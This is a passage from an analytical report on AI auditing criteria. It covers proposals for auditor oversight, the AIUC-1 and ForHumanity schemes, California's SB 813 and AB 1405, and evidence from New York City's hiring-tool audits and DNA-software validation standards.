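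These demands are compatible if the requirement and the measure come from different people. Suppose a developer's safety policy forbids releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer proposes a multiple-choice biology quiz, on which the model does badly. The auditor thinks the quiz is a poor measure of practical help and instead has novices plan a harmless laboratory procedure with and without the model. Before the trial, the auditor writes down how many novices will take part, how to score their plans and how large an improvement counts as "substantial". The criteria for this audit are then fixed in advance, though another auditor might have chosen different ones.

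The auditor's choice of a trial over a quiz is mostly technical, but deciding how large an improvement is acceptable is a choice about public risk, like setting the school chatbot's pass mark. Letting auditors choose the metrics is therefore easier to defend than letting them set the pass marks.

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much an auditor takes on the company's word. They consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer, but they want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon. But two auditors could both work at the second level and still set very different thresholds for "substantial" help.

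### An auditor of auditors

To keep this freedom in check, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It writes conduct rules for firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can bar them from doing these audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules.

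The AI version would similarly need final government approval for its standards, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the biology example, its inspectors could ask for the auditor's working papers and check whether the auditor had set the threshold before seeing the results. They might find that the auditor had dropped the hardest tasks halfway through. Without an inspection, perhaps only the developer would see those papers, and the developer has no reason to complain about a pass.

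The PCAOB leaves the accounting rules to FASB, so an AI body that copied it closely would improve auditors' conduct but wouldn't supply the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want the AI body to move as fast as the private sector, but auditors would lose most of their speed if government officials had to approve every new test. It would be better for the government to approve general standards on matters such as sample sizes and conflicts of interest, and for inspectors to examine individual tests afterwards. Some bad tests would then remain in use until inspectors caught them.

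### AIUC-1, a standard from an insurer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped to develop AIUC-1, argues that older frameworks were written before agents became a mainstream concern for businesses. An agent's mistake can trigger further actions in connected systems, so retraining the model later may not undo the damage. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and gained AIUC-1 certification in May, also lists Stanford, MIT, the law firm Orrick and the research organisation MITRE among the standard's contributors.

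Suppose the school chatbot can also look up pupils' records and email their teachers, which makes it an agent. The early editions of AIUC-1 require a company to appoint outside experts at least every three months to test for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception.

The main evidence is the experts' report. An auditor would check that the experts were independent of the company, that they tested the version on sale to schools, and that they covered each type of harmful output within the past three months. The auditor would also ask what the company had done about any failures, and would then decide whether the company meets the requirement.

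This requirement goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because an outsider has to send the chatbot difficult messages. The testers might well find its dangerous advice to distressed pupils, because high-risk advice is on the list. But the requirement sets no maximum failure rate. If the testers report 20 harmful answers in 2,000, one auditor might accept the company's plan to fix them and another might not. A school district that wants a refusal rate of at least 99.5 per cent would still have to ask for the testers' report.

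AIUC also authorises outside firms to carry out audits. The compliance firm Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. Sensiba tells companies that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives them a head start on AIUC's standard, because the two standards' controls overlap on governance and data security. But AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Under the ISO system, a separate accreditation body would check them, and could act if the standard's owner preferred lenient firms.

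AIUC also sells insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary audit firm lacks, since weak criteria would lead to more claims. This incentive is useful but limited, because an insurer loses money only on harms that lead to a claim under the policy, and only up to the policy's limit. A pupil harmed by following bad advice, for example, may never sue. AIUC's stake is also smaller if other insurers carry most of the risk.

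### ForHumanity's criteria

ForHumanity, a US charity founded by Ryan Carrier, writes audit criteria but doesn't perform audits. Volunteers draft the criteria together, and the charity has produced schemes for particular laws, including European data protection law and New York City's hiring law. It also trains and certifies individual auditors, and licenses its criteria to firms that want to use them commercially.

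Its schemes repeatedly require an ethics committee, with members trained in the ethics of algorithms, to take responsibility for ethical choices in a system's design. The employer with the hiring tool might ask its committee whether to measure selection rates among all applicants or only among qualified ones. Suppose the committee chooses all applicants and records its reasons.

The auditor would read the committee's terms of reference, check the members' training records and look for the decision in the committee's log. ForHumanity writes its criteria so that the result is either compliant or non-compliant, and an employer whose documents are in order is compliant.

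This design makes verdicts more consistent, because two auditors will usually agree on whether a trained committee exists and has recorded a decision. They might disagree on whether the decision was good, but they don't have to judge that under this requirement. ForHumanity has other criteria for bias testing, but the employer could satisfy this one while using a tool that rejects half the qualified applicants in group B. The requirement is still useful, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could later find out who chose the measure and why.

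| | AIUC-1 | ForHumanity's schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AIUC, with universities, a law firm and security bodies | Volunteers, coordinated by the charity |
| Who audits | Firms that AIUC accredits | Licensed firms, with auditors trained by ForHumanity |
| Who earns money | AIUC, from certification and insurance; audit firms, from fees | ForHumanity, from licences; audit firms, from fees |
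| How the criteria change | AIUC updates them every quarter | Volunteers revise them, and ForHumanity seeks regulators' approval for some schemes |

ForHumanity has less to gain than AIUC from any one company's certificate. But its licence income depends on audit firms wanting to use its criteria, so it still faces some commercial pressure. It also relies on volunteers, who may include employees of companies that will face the audits.

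### The accountants' joint certificate

On 19 October 2026 AIUC partnered with the much larger American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations were offering what they described as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's existing report on how service companies protect their customers' data.

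In a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant examines a company's controls against criteria written by the AICPA and follows the AICPA's conduct rules. For the school chatbot, the accountant might check that only authorised staff can read pupils' records and that the company closes the accounts of people who leave. The AIUC-1 part would cover the agent, for example whether a pupil could trick it into emailing someone else's record. A company that controls its staff's accounts very well could easily fail that test.

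The accounting profession already writes some of the criteria its members use, including those for SOC 2, so auditor-written criteria have a precedent outside AI start-ups. Through the partnership, AIUC gains the involvement of professionals who are bound by a code of ethics and can lose their licences. Accountants gain criteria for testing how an agent behaves, which SOC 2 doesn't cover.

The two halves of a combined certificate change at different speeds. In late October 2026 the AICPA proposed an update to its SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). The consultation alone takes 11 weeks, while AIUC updates its standard every quarter. The AICPA's process gives customers and smaller firms a better chance to object, but AIUC can add new attacks to its tests sooner. Readers of a combined certificate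 will need to know which edition of each standard the auditor used.

### California drops its commission

As it stood in June 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two members would have come from AI companies, one large and one small. The other five would have been an academic, a representative each for civil society and workers, the president of the state's accountancy board and the Attorney General, though the last two could have sent someone else.

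The commission would have published two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have covered what a system had to do to comply with state law. An advanced safety standard would have been for systems that went substantially beyond this and achieved demonstrable results. For the hiring tool, the minimum might have been compliance with discrimination law, while an advanced standard could have required good results for qualified applicants in every group. Specially designated auditors, called IVOs as in the federal proposals, would have applied the advanced standards.

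Even this version gave auditors a way to write criteria, because independent experts could submit advanced standards to the commission, which would have decided whether to adopt them. Supporters liked this division of roles. In a letter reproduced by the committee, the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described a system in which the state would set the outcomes it wanted and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

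The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September has no commission and neither kind of standard, so the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about seven commissioners no longer applies. Instead, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop a process for designating IVOs. Each applicant must submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, along with proof of its competence.

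The agency must publish the criteria by which it judges applicants. It has to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from these companies, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also review existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

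Suppose two firms apply. One proposes to test school chatbots with 2,000 disguised weapons requests and a pass mark of 99.9 per cent, and the other with 200 obvious requests and a pass mark of 95 per cent. Both have qualified staff and no financial ties to chatbot companies. The agency could reject the second firm because its plan shows a poor grasp of the risk. But the law doesn't require the agency to set a common pass mark or to find each method adequate, so it could designate both. California has mostly chosen to regulate auditors and let them set the standards. The federal draft from June would instead require an official to find every part of an applicant's plan adequate.

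The agency can suspend or end a designation and must write procedures for doing so. The grounds it must consider include failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

### A voluntary scheme with a small role in court

No developer has to hire an IVO. The bill's author described the framework as voluntary and flexible in Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has another year to prepare, so the first designations may not come until 2028. After that, companies will pay for an assessment only if customers, insurers or the prospect of a lawsuit make it worthwhile.

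An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, describes changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence, and lists any changes to the information in its application. That information includes the proposed benchmarks, so if the firm with the 95 per cent pass mark lowered it to 90, the change should appear in the report.

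However, the law doesn't require an IVO to report how many companies it has passed and failed, so legislators could learn that an IVO had changed its tests without learning that no client had ever failed them. IVOs can also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they keep the full information for five years and, as far as they safely can, explain what they have removed.

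The law gives audits a modest role in court. Suppose a family sues the chatbot company over advice it gave their child. The company can point to an audit carried out under a standard identified through the new law, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The family can reply that the auditor tested weapons requests and never looked at self-harm. Nor does failing to meet a standard by itself make the company liable. An early version of the bill in 2025 would have gone further, giving certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

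It is also unclear whether a test devised by an IVO counts as a "standard identified" under the law. The agency identifies existing standards when it writes its criteria, but the law does not equate an IVO's proposed methods with those standards. A company that paid for an assessment under an IVO's own criteria might have to argue this point before the audit helped it.

### The auditor registry

From 1 January 2029, California's companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to register with the same agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of how well a chatbot writes poetry wouldn't count.

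To register, an auditor must submit its operating procedure, with references to any standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets. If a firm advertises that its bias test is "scientifically validated", a customer can look up the basis the firm gave for that claim.

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This requirement could constrain an information security audit considerably. But there may be no such standard for auditing how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers, in which case the auditor will use its own criteria.

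The audit report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and where the evidence was incomplete. This rule would have forced the chatbot's auditor to disclose any part of the agreed scope it hadn't tested. But the auditor only has to give the report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. To see the report, a school district would have to make it a condition of the contract.

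AB 1405 also has stricter conduct rules than SB 813. Auditors can't examine systems or controls they materially designed for the client, or look for a job with the client during the audit. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if that person worked on its subject matter for the client in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and members of the public can report misconduct.

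Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's report and independence rules by following their profession's requirements, including the AICPA's code of conduct and standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's Board of Accountancy to investigate. A specialist in testing models instead faces removal from the registry, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, so the two may answer to different bodies for the same mistake.

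Neither law requires AI companies to undergo audits, but other laws may soon. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Marking against one's own yardstick

An auditor who writes the criteria can make them easy to meet, and the clients who pay the fees will rarely object. This can happen without dishonesty. A cybersecurity firm will naturally fill a standard with the security tests it knows how to perform, and may give little thought to what a chatbot tells a lonely teenager.

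California's ban on auditing one's own work probably doesn't prevent auditors from writing the standards they audit against. The ban covers systems, controls and similar subject matter that the auditor designed or operated for the client, whereas criteria are used to judge those things. A firm that wrote a chatbot company's testing procedure couldn't audit that procedure, but it could write the standard and then audit the company against it.

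One remedy is to separate the standard's author from the auditor, as ForHumanity and AIUC have done to some extent. If Schellman wanted to pass a client that clearly failed an AIUC-1 requirement, it couldn't rewrite the requirement. The separation is weaker if the author's income also depends on certificates, and weaker still if the author chooses which firms may audit. A fairly simple improvement would be for an independent body to accredit the auditors for AIUC-1.

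Outside approval also helps, but only if the approver can recognise a bad test. An agency with no staff who have tried to break a language model may end up checking only that the application is complete. SB 813's working groups could supply some of this expertise, though engineers from AI companies may be reluctant to recommend tests that their own products would fail.

### Results that readers can't compare

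Suppose two auditors test two chatbots. The first uses openly worded harmful requests, and its client's chatbot refuses 99 per cent of them. The second disguises harmful requests as homework, and its client's chatbot refuses 96 per cent. The second chatbot may well be safer, but a school district that sees only the scores will choose the first.

Publishing the criteria would let the district see that the tests differed, but the district still couldn't tell which chatbot was safer unless somebody gave both the same test. A public body could arrange this by having every approved auditor run a small set of common, secret requests alongside its own. Auditors could still invent better tests, and the common requests would show roughly how the chatbots compared. SB 813 doesn't require a common test, but the agency could raise the idea with its working groups.

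### A market for easy passes

Auditor-written criteria also make it easier for a company to do the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic warned about, because it can ask several auditors what criteria they would use and hire the most lenient one. The company could then get a favourable result even if that auditor applied its criteria honestly.

Common criteria don't entirely solve this problem, because an auditor can still put less effort into the evidence. Licensed accountants issue SOC reports using established criteria, yet the Journal of Accountancy (2026) noted that technology vendors were promising "fast and easy" reports. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

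Disclosing changes would make it easier to notice when an auditor loosens its criteria. Suppose an IVO lowers its pass mark for school chatbots from 99 to 95 per cent in March. Its annual report might not mention this until the following January. If the firm is also a registered auditor, it has 90 days to update its public entry, but only if the change makes that entry materially inaccurate or incomplete. An entry that never gave the pass mark might not need correcting. A district that bought a chatbot in April could easily assume that the certificate still meant 99 per cent. Auditors could avoid this by putting the edition of the criteria on every certificate and publishing a dated list of changes, with the number of clients that passed and failed under each edition.

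## What audits under written criteria have found

New York City employers have posted audits that use a fixed formula since July 2023, and American crime laboratories have had a written standard for testing DNA software since 2020. In both cases, auditors could follow the criteria and still miss important problems, or find them without anything changing as a result. It is much harder to tell whether they would have done better without the criteria.

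### The New York formulas

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers can't use such a tool without an audit from the past year, and they must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculations in its 2023 rules. For a tool that picks people, the auditor works out two figures for each category:

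- Selection rate = people selected in the category ÷ people in the category who applied
- Impact ratio = the category's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected category

In the department's example, a tool that screens résumés picks 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48 and 47 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the picking to the employer. For these, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample:

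- Scoring rate = people in the category who score above the median ÷ people in the category
- Impact ratio = the category's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any category

The auditor calculates up to 23 ratios, covering sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor can leave out a category with less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify doing so and report the category's size and rate.

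The employer hires the auditor, but an auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material financial interest in either.

The rules set no pass mark. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". About 64 per cent of Hispanic applicants score above the median but only 37.5 per cent of white applicants do, a ratio of 0.58, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Both are far below the four-fifths guideline, yet the employer could post these figures and keep using the tool. The *DCWP AEDT FAQ* explains that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

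The scoring formula can also miss a large disparity among the top scorers, however careful the auditor is. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 52 from A and 48 from B score above the median. The impact ratio for B is 0.92, which looks acceptable. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 16 are from A and four from B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, and the law doesn't require the audit to report that figure.

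### Counting the audits

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers and obtained two more reports.

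Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. Most of the employers were in the sample because they hire graduates of Cornell University, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

The study can't show that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same tool does not. The law does not cover a company that gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 45 per cent, and an applicant has no way to check those percentages.

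Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 20 did, 18 audits would be close to full compliance, but if 300 did, they would be only 6 per cent. Some of the 18 employers that posted audits may not have needed one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, is still looking for an auditor, has hidden a bad result, or has posted the report where nobody can find it.

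The employers' replies don't settle it either. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City. The law may have changed that company's behaviour, but in a count of audits it looks the same as an employer that ignored the law.

The published results may be unrepresentative too. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. (The paper puts the share above 0.8 at 96 per cent, though its counts give nearly 98.) In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

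A company with a bad ratio might reasonably decide that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing evidence a plaintiff could use. A daily fine of $1,500 adds up to $547,500 over a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost an employer much more. Wright and colleagues can't prove that any company made this choice, but they learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

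### Inside the published audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours, partly because some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is much higher than the earlier figure of 2.3 per cent of ratios (nine in 386), partly because a single audit can contain 23 ratios. If 2.3 per cent of ratios were low and the low ones were spread at random, about 40 per cent of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one. The later collection was also several times larger.

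Audits using the formula found disparities and made some of them public. Researchers could also combine the figures in one dataset, which would have been nearly impossible if each auditor had invented a measure. These are advantages of written criteria, and the criticisms below would have been harder to make without them.

The city's formula divides by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these to disagreements about which groups can serve as the comparison.

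Suppose the hiring tool that picked 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B also picked three of four applicants from a group C. Group C makes up just under 2 per cent of the sample. If the auditor leaves it out, B's ratio is 0.84. If the auditor includes it, C's rate of 75 per cent becomes the divisor and B's ratio is 0.56. It is sensible not to judge a tool by four people, but an auditor could defend either calculation, and the results fall on opposite sides of 0.8. Even the department made an error in its own worked example. One table shows the résumé tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the figures in the table that divides them by sex add up to 172 of 395, which would lower their ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.

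Missing data can move the results even further. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a tool selected *s* of *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). With 50 unknown applicants, group B's rate could be anything from 28 to 61 per cent, and its ratio to group A's anything from 0.56 to 1.23.

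On this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. The second figure is probably more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

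A few audits contained no evidence about real applicants. Auditors can use "test data" if an employer has too little data from actual use, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race, so an audit based on them will usually show little difference between groups. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, the department has set no requirements for test data and no standard of statistical significance, and lets employers rely on the auditor to decide whether there is enough real data. The summary only has to explain where the data came from.

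Employers can also enlarge small samples by pooling their data with other companies that use the same tool. But an employer may then post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants, and readers often can't tell. Companies may also use the same score differently. An airline and a bank, for example, may set very different cut-offs.

### The review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public agencies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Its reviewers interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, and placed test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells the audits the law requires and did about a fifth of those in Gerchick's collection.

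DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so it is not surprising that it found few.

The reviewers then rechecked 32 companies whose posted audits the department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. These concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

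The 17 are potential violations that no court has ruled on, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review provides good evidence of how the department read those reports but almost none about employers that posted no audit.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why complaints were so rare. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department has that power but rarely uses it. If the department does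 have the power, it could ask employers how they weigh a tool's score, which outsiders need to know but can't find out.

### A standard for DNA software

Crime-scene DNA is often a mixture from several people. Many laboratories interpret these mixtures with probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how many times more probable the DNA readings would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if the suspect had not (the likelihood ratio). The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, reported in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it.

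Before a laboratory uses such a program in real cases, it has to test it on samples from known contributors. ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. The tests are meant to establish where the software stops being reliable, for example when a mixture contains too little DNA or DNA from too many people.

Judges use the results to decide whether to admit evidence. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded the software's output because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories' own tests had established. In a third, *Anderson*, the court counted compliance with standards, including the board's, in favour of admitting the evidence.

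*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five reports, the only ones in a public repository run by an association of crime laboratory directors. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. The researchers call the tests in these reports audits, though a laboratory testing a program it wants to use is closer to an internal auditor than to an independent one.

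They first listed every requirement for laboratories that contained the word "shall". Many were ambiguous, so they wrote down the most permissive reading of each and checked whether anything in a report could satisfy it. All five reports passed. The researchers then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared them with what the laboratories had done. Finally, they reread the wording to find out how a report could satisfy the requirements but miss the aims.

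One problem was that the standard left some concepts undefined. It defines validation partly as showing that the software meets its "predetermined specifications", but does not require the laboratory to set any. Maryland's laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed as expected. It had not stated beforehand what rate would be unacceptable, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure. A New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The standard also does not define "limitations", and none of the four laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

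The standard also let laboratories judge connected requirements separately. Under requirement 4.1.3, tests must address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and under 4.1.4 they must evaluate the settings that users enter. The most important setting is the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. In real cases nobody knows the true number, and analysts often get it wrong. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the program then missed several true contributors.

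Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the correct number when they measured its error rates. In separate experiments, they tested the effect of changing the settings but did not measure error rates. This can satisfy both requirements, but neither set of experiments shows how often the program and a fallible analyst together would wrongly implicate someone, which is what a defendant needs to know.

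Vague wording also caused problems. Requirement 4.1.5 requires a laboratory to "consider" the effect of estimating too many or too few contributors. A laboratory can do this by changing the number in a few runs and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. An annex calls for "sufficient" studies but sets no minimum and doesn't require laboratories to justify the number. To test whether repeated runs gave similar answers, New York's laboratory used eight samples in 2021 and Maryland's used one. Palm Beach's laboratory didn't repeat this test for its new version of the program and relied partly on its study of an older version.

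Requirement 4.1.3 also calls for samples that represent the cases a laboratory intends to analyse, but the laboratory doesn't have to write down what those cases are. Relatives have similar DNA, which makes false positives more likely. Colorado and Maryland deliberately made mixtures from relatives. The other reports mention only varying amounts of shared DNA, which almost any set of mixtures would have.

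Jin and colleagues suspect that these gaps are connected to a fourth fault, that the board fitted the standard to what laboratories were already doing. Three of the five reports were finished before the standard existed, and a fourth doesn't mention it, yet all five could pass. If laboratories can meet a standard without changing anything, it may lend authority to their old habits but not improve them. The laboratories may instead have been doing good work already, but that is hard to reconcile with a report that never states what would count as a bad result.

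The finding that all five passed depends on the most generous reading of every requirement, and the researchers treated two requirements as met whatever the laboratory did. A strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only Maryland's laboratory claimed to comply with ASB 018. All five studies concerned STRmix, and the researchers expect that around 100 such reports exist in the United States. Two of the paper's five authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, which gave them the knowledge to spot the gaps but may also have shaped which gaps they looked for. Even so, the study shows how little the text of the standard requires, and the standard's writers control that text.

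### Wrong, loose or unenforced

These failures have three different causes, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

| Cause | New York City's hiring audits | Tests of DNA software |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion measures the wrong thing | The median score stands in for the employer's real cut-off, and selection rates ignore qualifications | The standard defines the "system" as software and hardware, without the analyst |
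| The criterion is too loose | Auditors can invent test data and differ over the comparison group; employers can decide that a tool isn't covered | "Address", "consider" and "sufficient" have no minimum |
| The criterion is sound but nobody enforces it | Employers must disclose when they first used a tool, but 86 per cent of audits lack the date | The study didn't examine enforcement |

One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine that every employer complies. Even if every employer in New York posted a flawless audit, readers would still not learn how many qualified applicants from group B a tool rejects, so that criterion is wrong for the purpose. If two honest auditors with the same data can report 0.84 and 0.56, the criterion is loose. Lam and colleagues wanted criteria on which an auditor could reach an unambiguous opinion. The city's impact ratio falls short of this because its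 formula leaves a choice open, which became clear only after 116 audits. The requirement to report when an employer first used a tool has neither problem, and a department that checked the reports would notice a missing date in minutes.

The rule on coverage is the most damaging fault in New York's law, because it also prevents enforcement. An inspector can't fine an employer for a missing audit without first proving how much weight managers gave a score. Wright and colleagues would require audits of any system that produces a score or ranking of applicants, however the employer claims to use it. That would cover some harmless tools, but it would let outsiders report missing audits.

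They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A minimum would give the audit consequences, but I'd be wary of adding one to the present formulas. An employer whose tool scored 0.75 would have a stronger reason to change the comparison group or look for a more lenient auditor, and the median would still not show what happened to the top 20 applicants.

ASB 018 mainly needs steps that a laboratory can't skip. The standard could require a laboratory to list the kinds of sample it expects to analyse, state in advance what error rate it would accept for each, run the tests with its own analysts' estimates, and rule out the kinds that fail. The board wouldn't have to choose the error rate, because a laboratory that wrote down 1 per cent and then found 1.3 would have to explain itself. Jin and colleagues would also involve people from outside laboratories in writing the standard,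 especially defence lawyers, who have a reason to ask what minimal compliance would allow.

### A fairer test of fixed criteria

An audit succeeds if it finds a real, serious fault, raises no false alarms, and leads somebody to act. By this measure, the laboratories behind *Ortiz* and *Johnston* did something useful, because their limits kept doubtful results from a jury. The number of audits posted and the share of auditors who follow the rules are poor measures of success. Wright and colleagues would judge Local Law 144 by whether discrimination in hiring falls, and they conclude that the law's design prevents anyone from knowing whether it has.

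These studies don't show whether fixing criteria in advance is better than leaving them to the auditor. They found flaws in audits that had written rules, but they had no comparison group of audits without such rules. An auditor free to choose the criteria might have tested the top 20 applicants, or might have generated random scores and written a more persuasive report about them.

In a direct test, different auditors would examine the same systems. Researchers could build several hiring tools with known faults, such as one that rejects qualified applicants from group B and another that marks down people with gaps in their employment. They would assign auditors at random to work from a fixed list of criteria, to write their own criteria before seeing any results, or to investigate as they pleased. All auditors would get the same time, access and fee. The researchers would then count the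 faults each group found and the false alarms it raised, and measure how often two auditors of the same tool agreed.

If auditors with a fixed list caught a given fault 60 per cent of the time and auditors free to choose what to check caught it 40 per cent of the time, such a trial would need about 97 auditors in each of those two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. New York's published audits came from only 11 identified audit firms, so the trial would probably have to use trainees or several teams from each firm.

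Existing records could provide an easier but weaker comparison. If the unpublished reports on DNA software became available, researchers could compare each laboratory's tests before and after it adopted ASB 018. Any improvement between the two New York reports, from 2016 and 2021, might not be due to the standard, because the later report doesn't mention it.

The hardest part of the trial would be choosing which faults to plant. How well a fixed list does will depend on how many of those faults are on it, so whoever picks the faults could decide the result before any auditor starts work. The researchers could draw the faults from past lawsuits and incident reports, and ask people who haven't seen the faults to write the list.

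## Whether auditors go easy on clients when they choose the yardstick

The company under audit usually picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor that also writes the criteria has a reason to make them easy to meet. There is little direct evidence on whether AI auditors do this. The most useful evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India and from three rounds of audits of large online platforms in Europe.

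### How a lenient yardstick wins business

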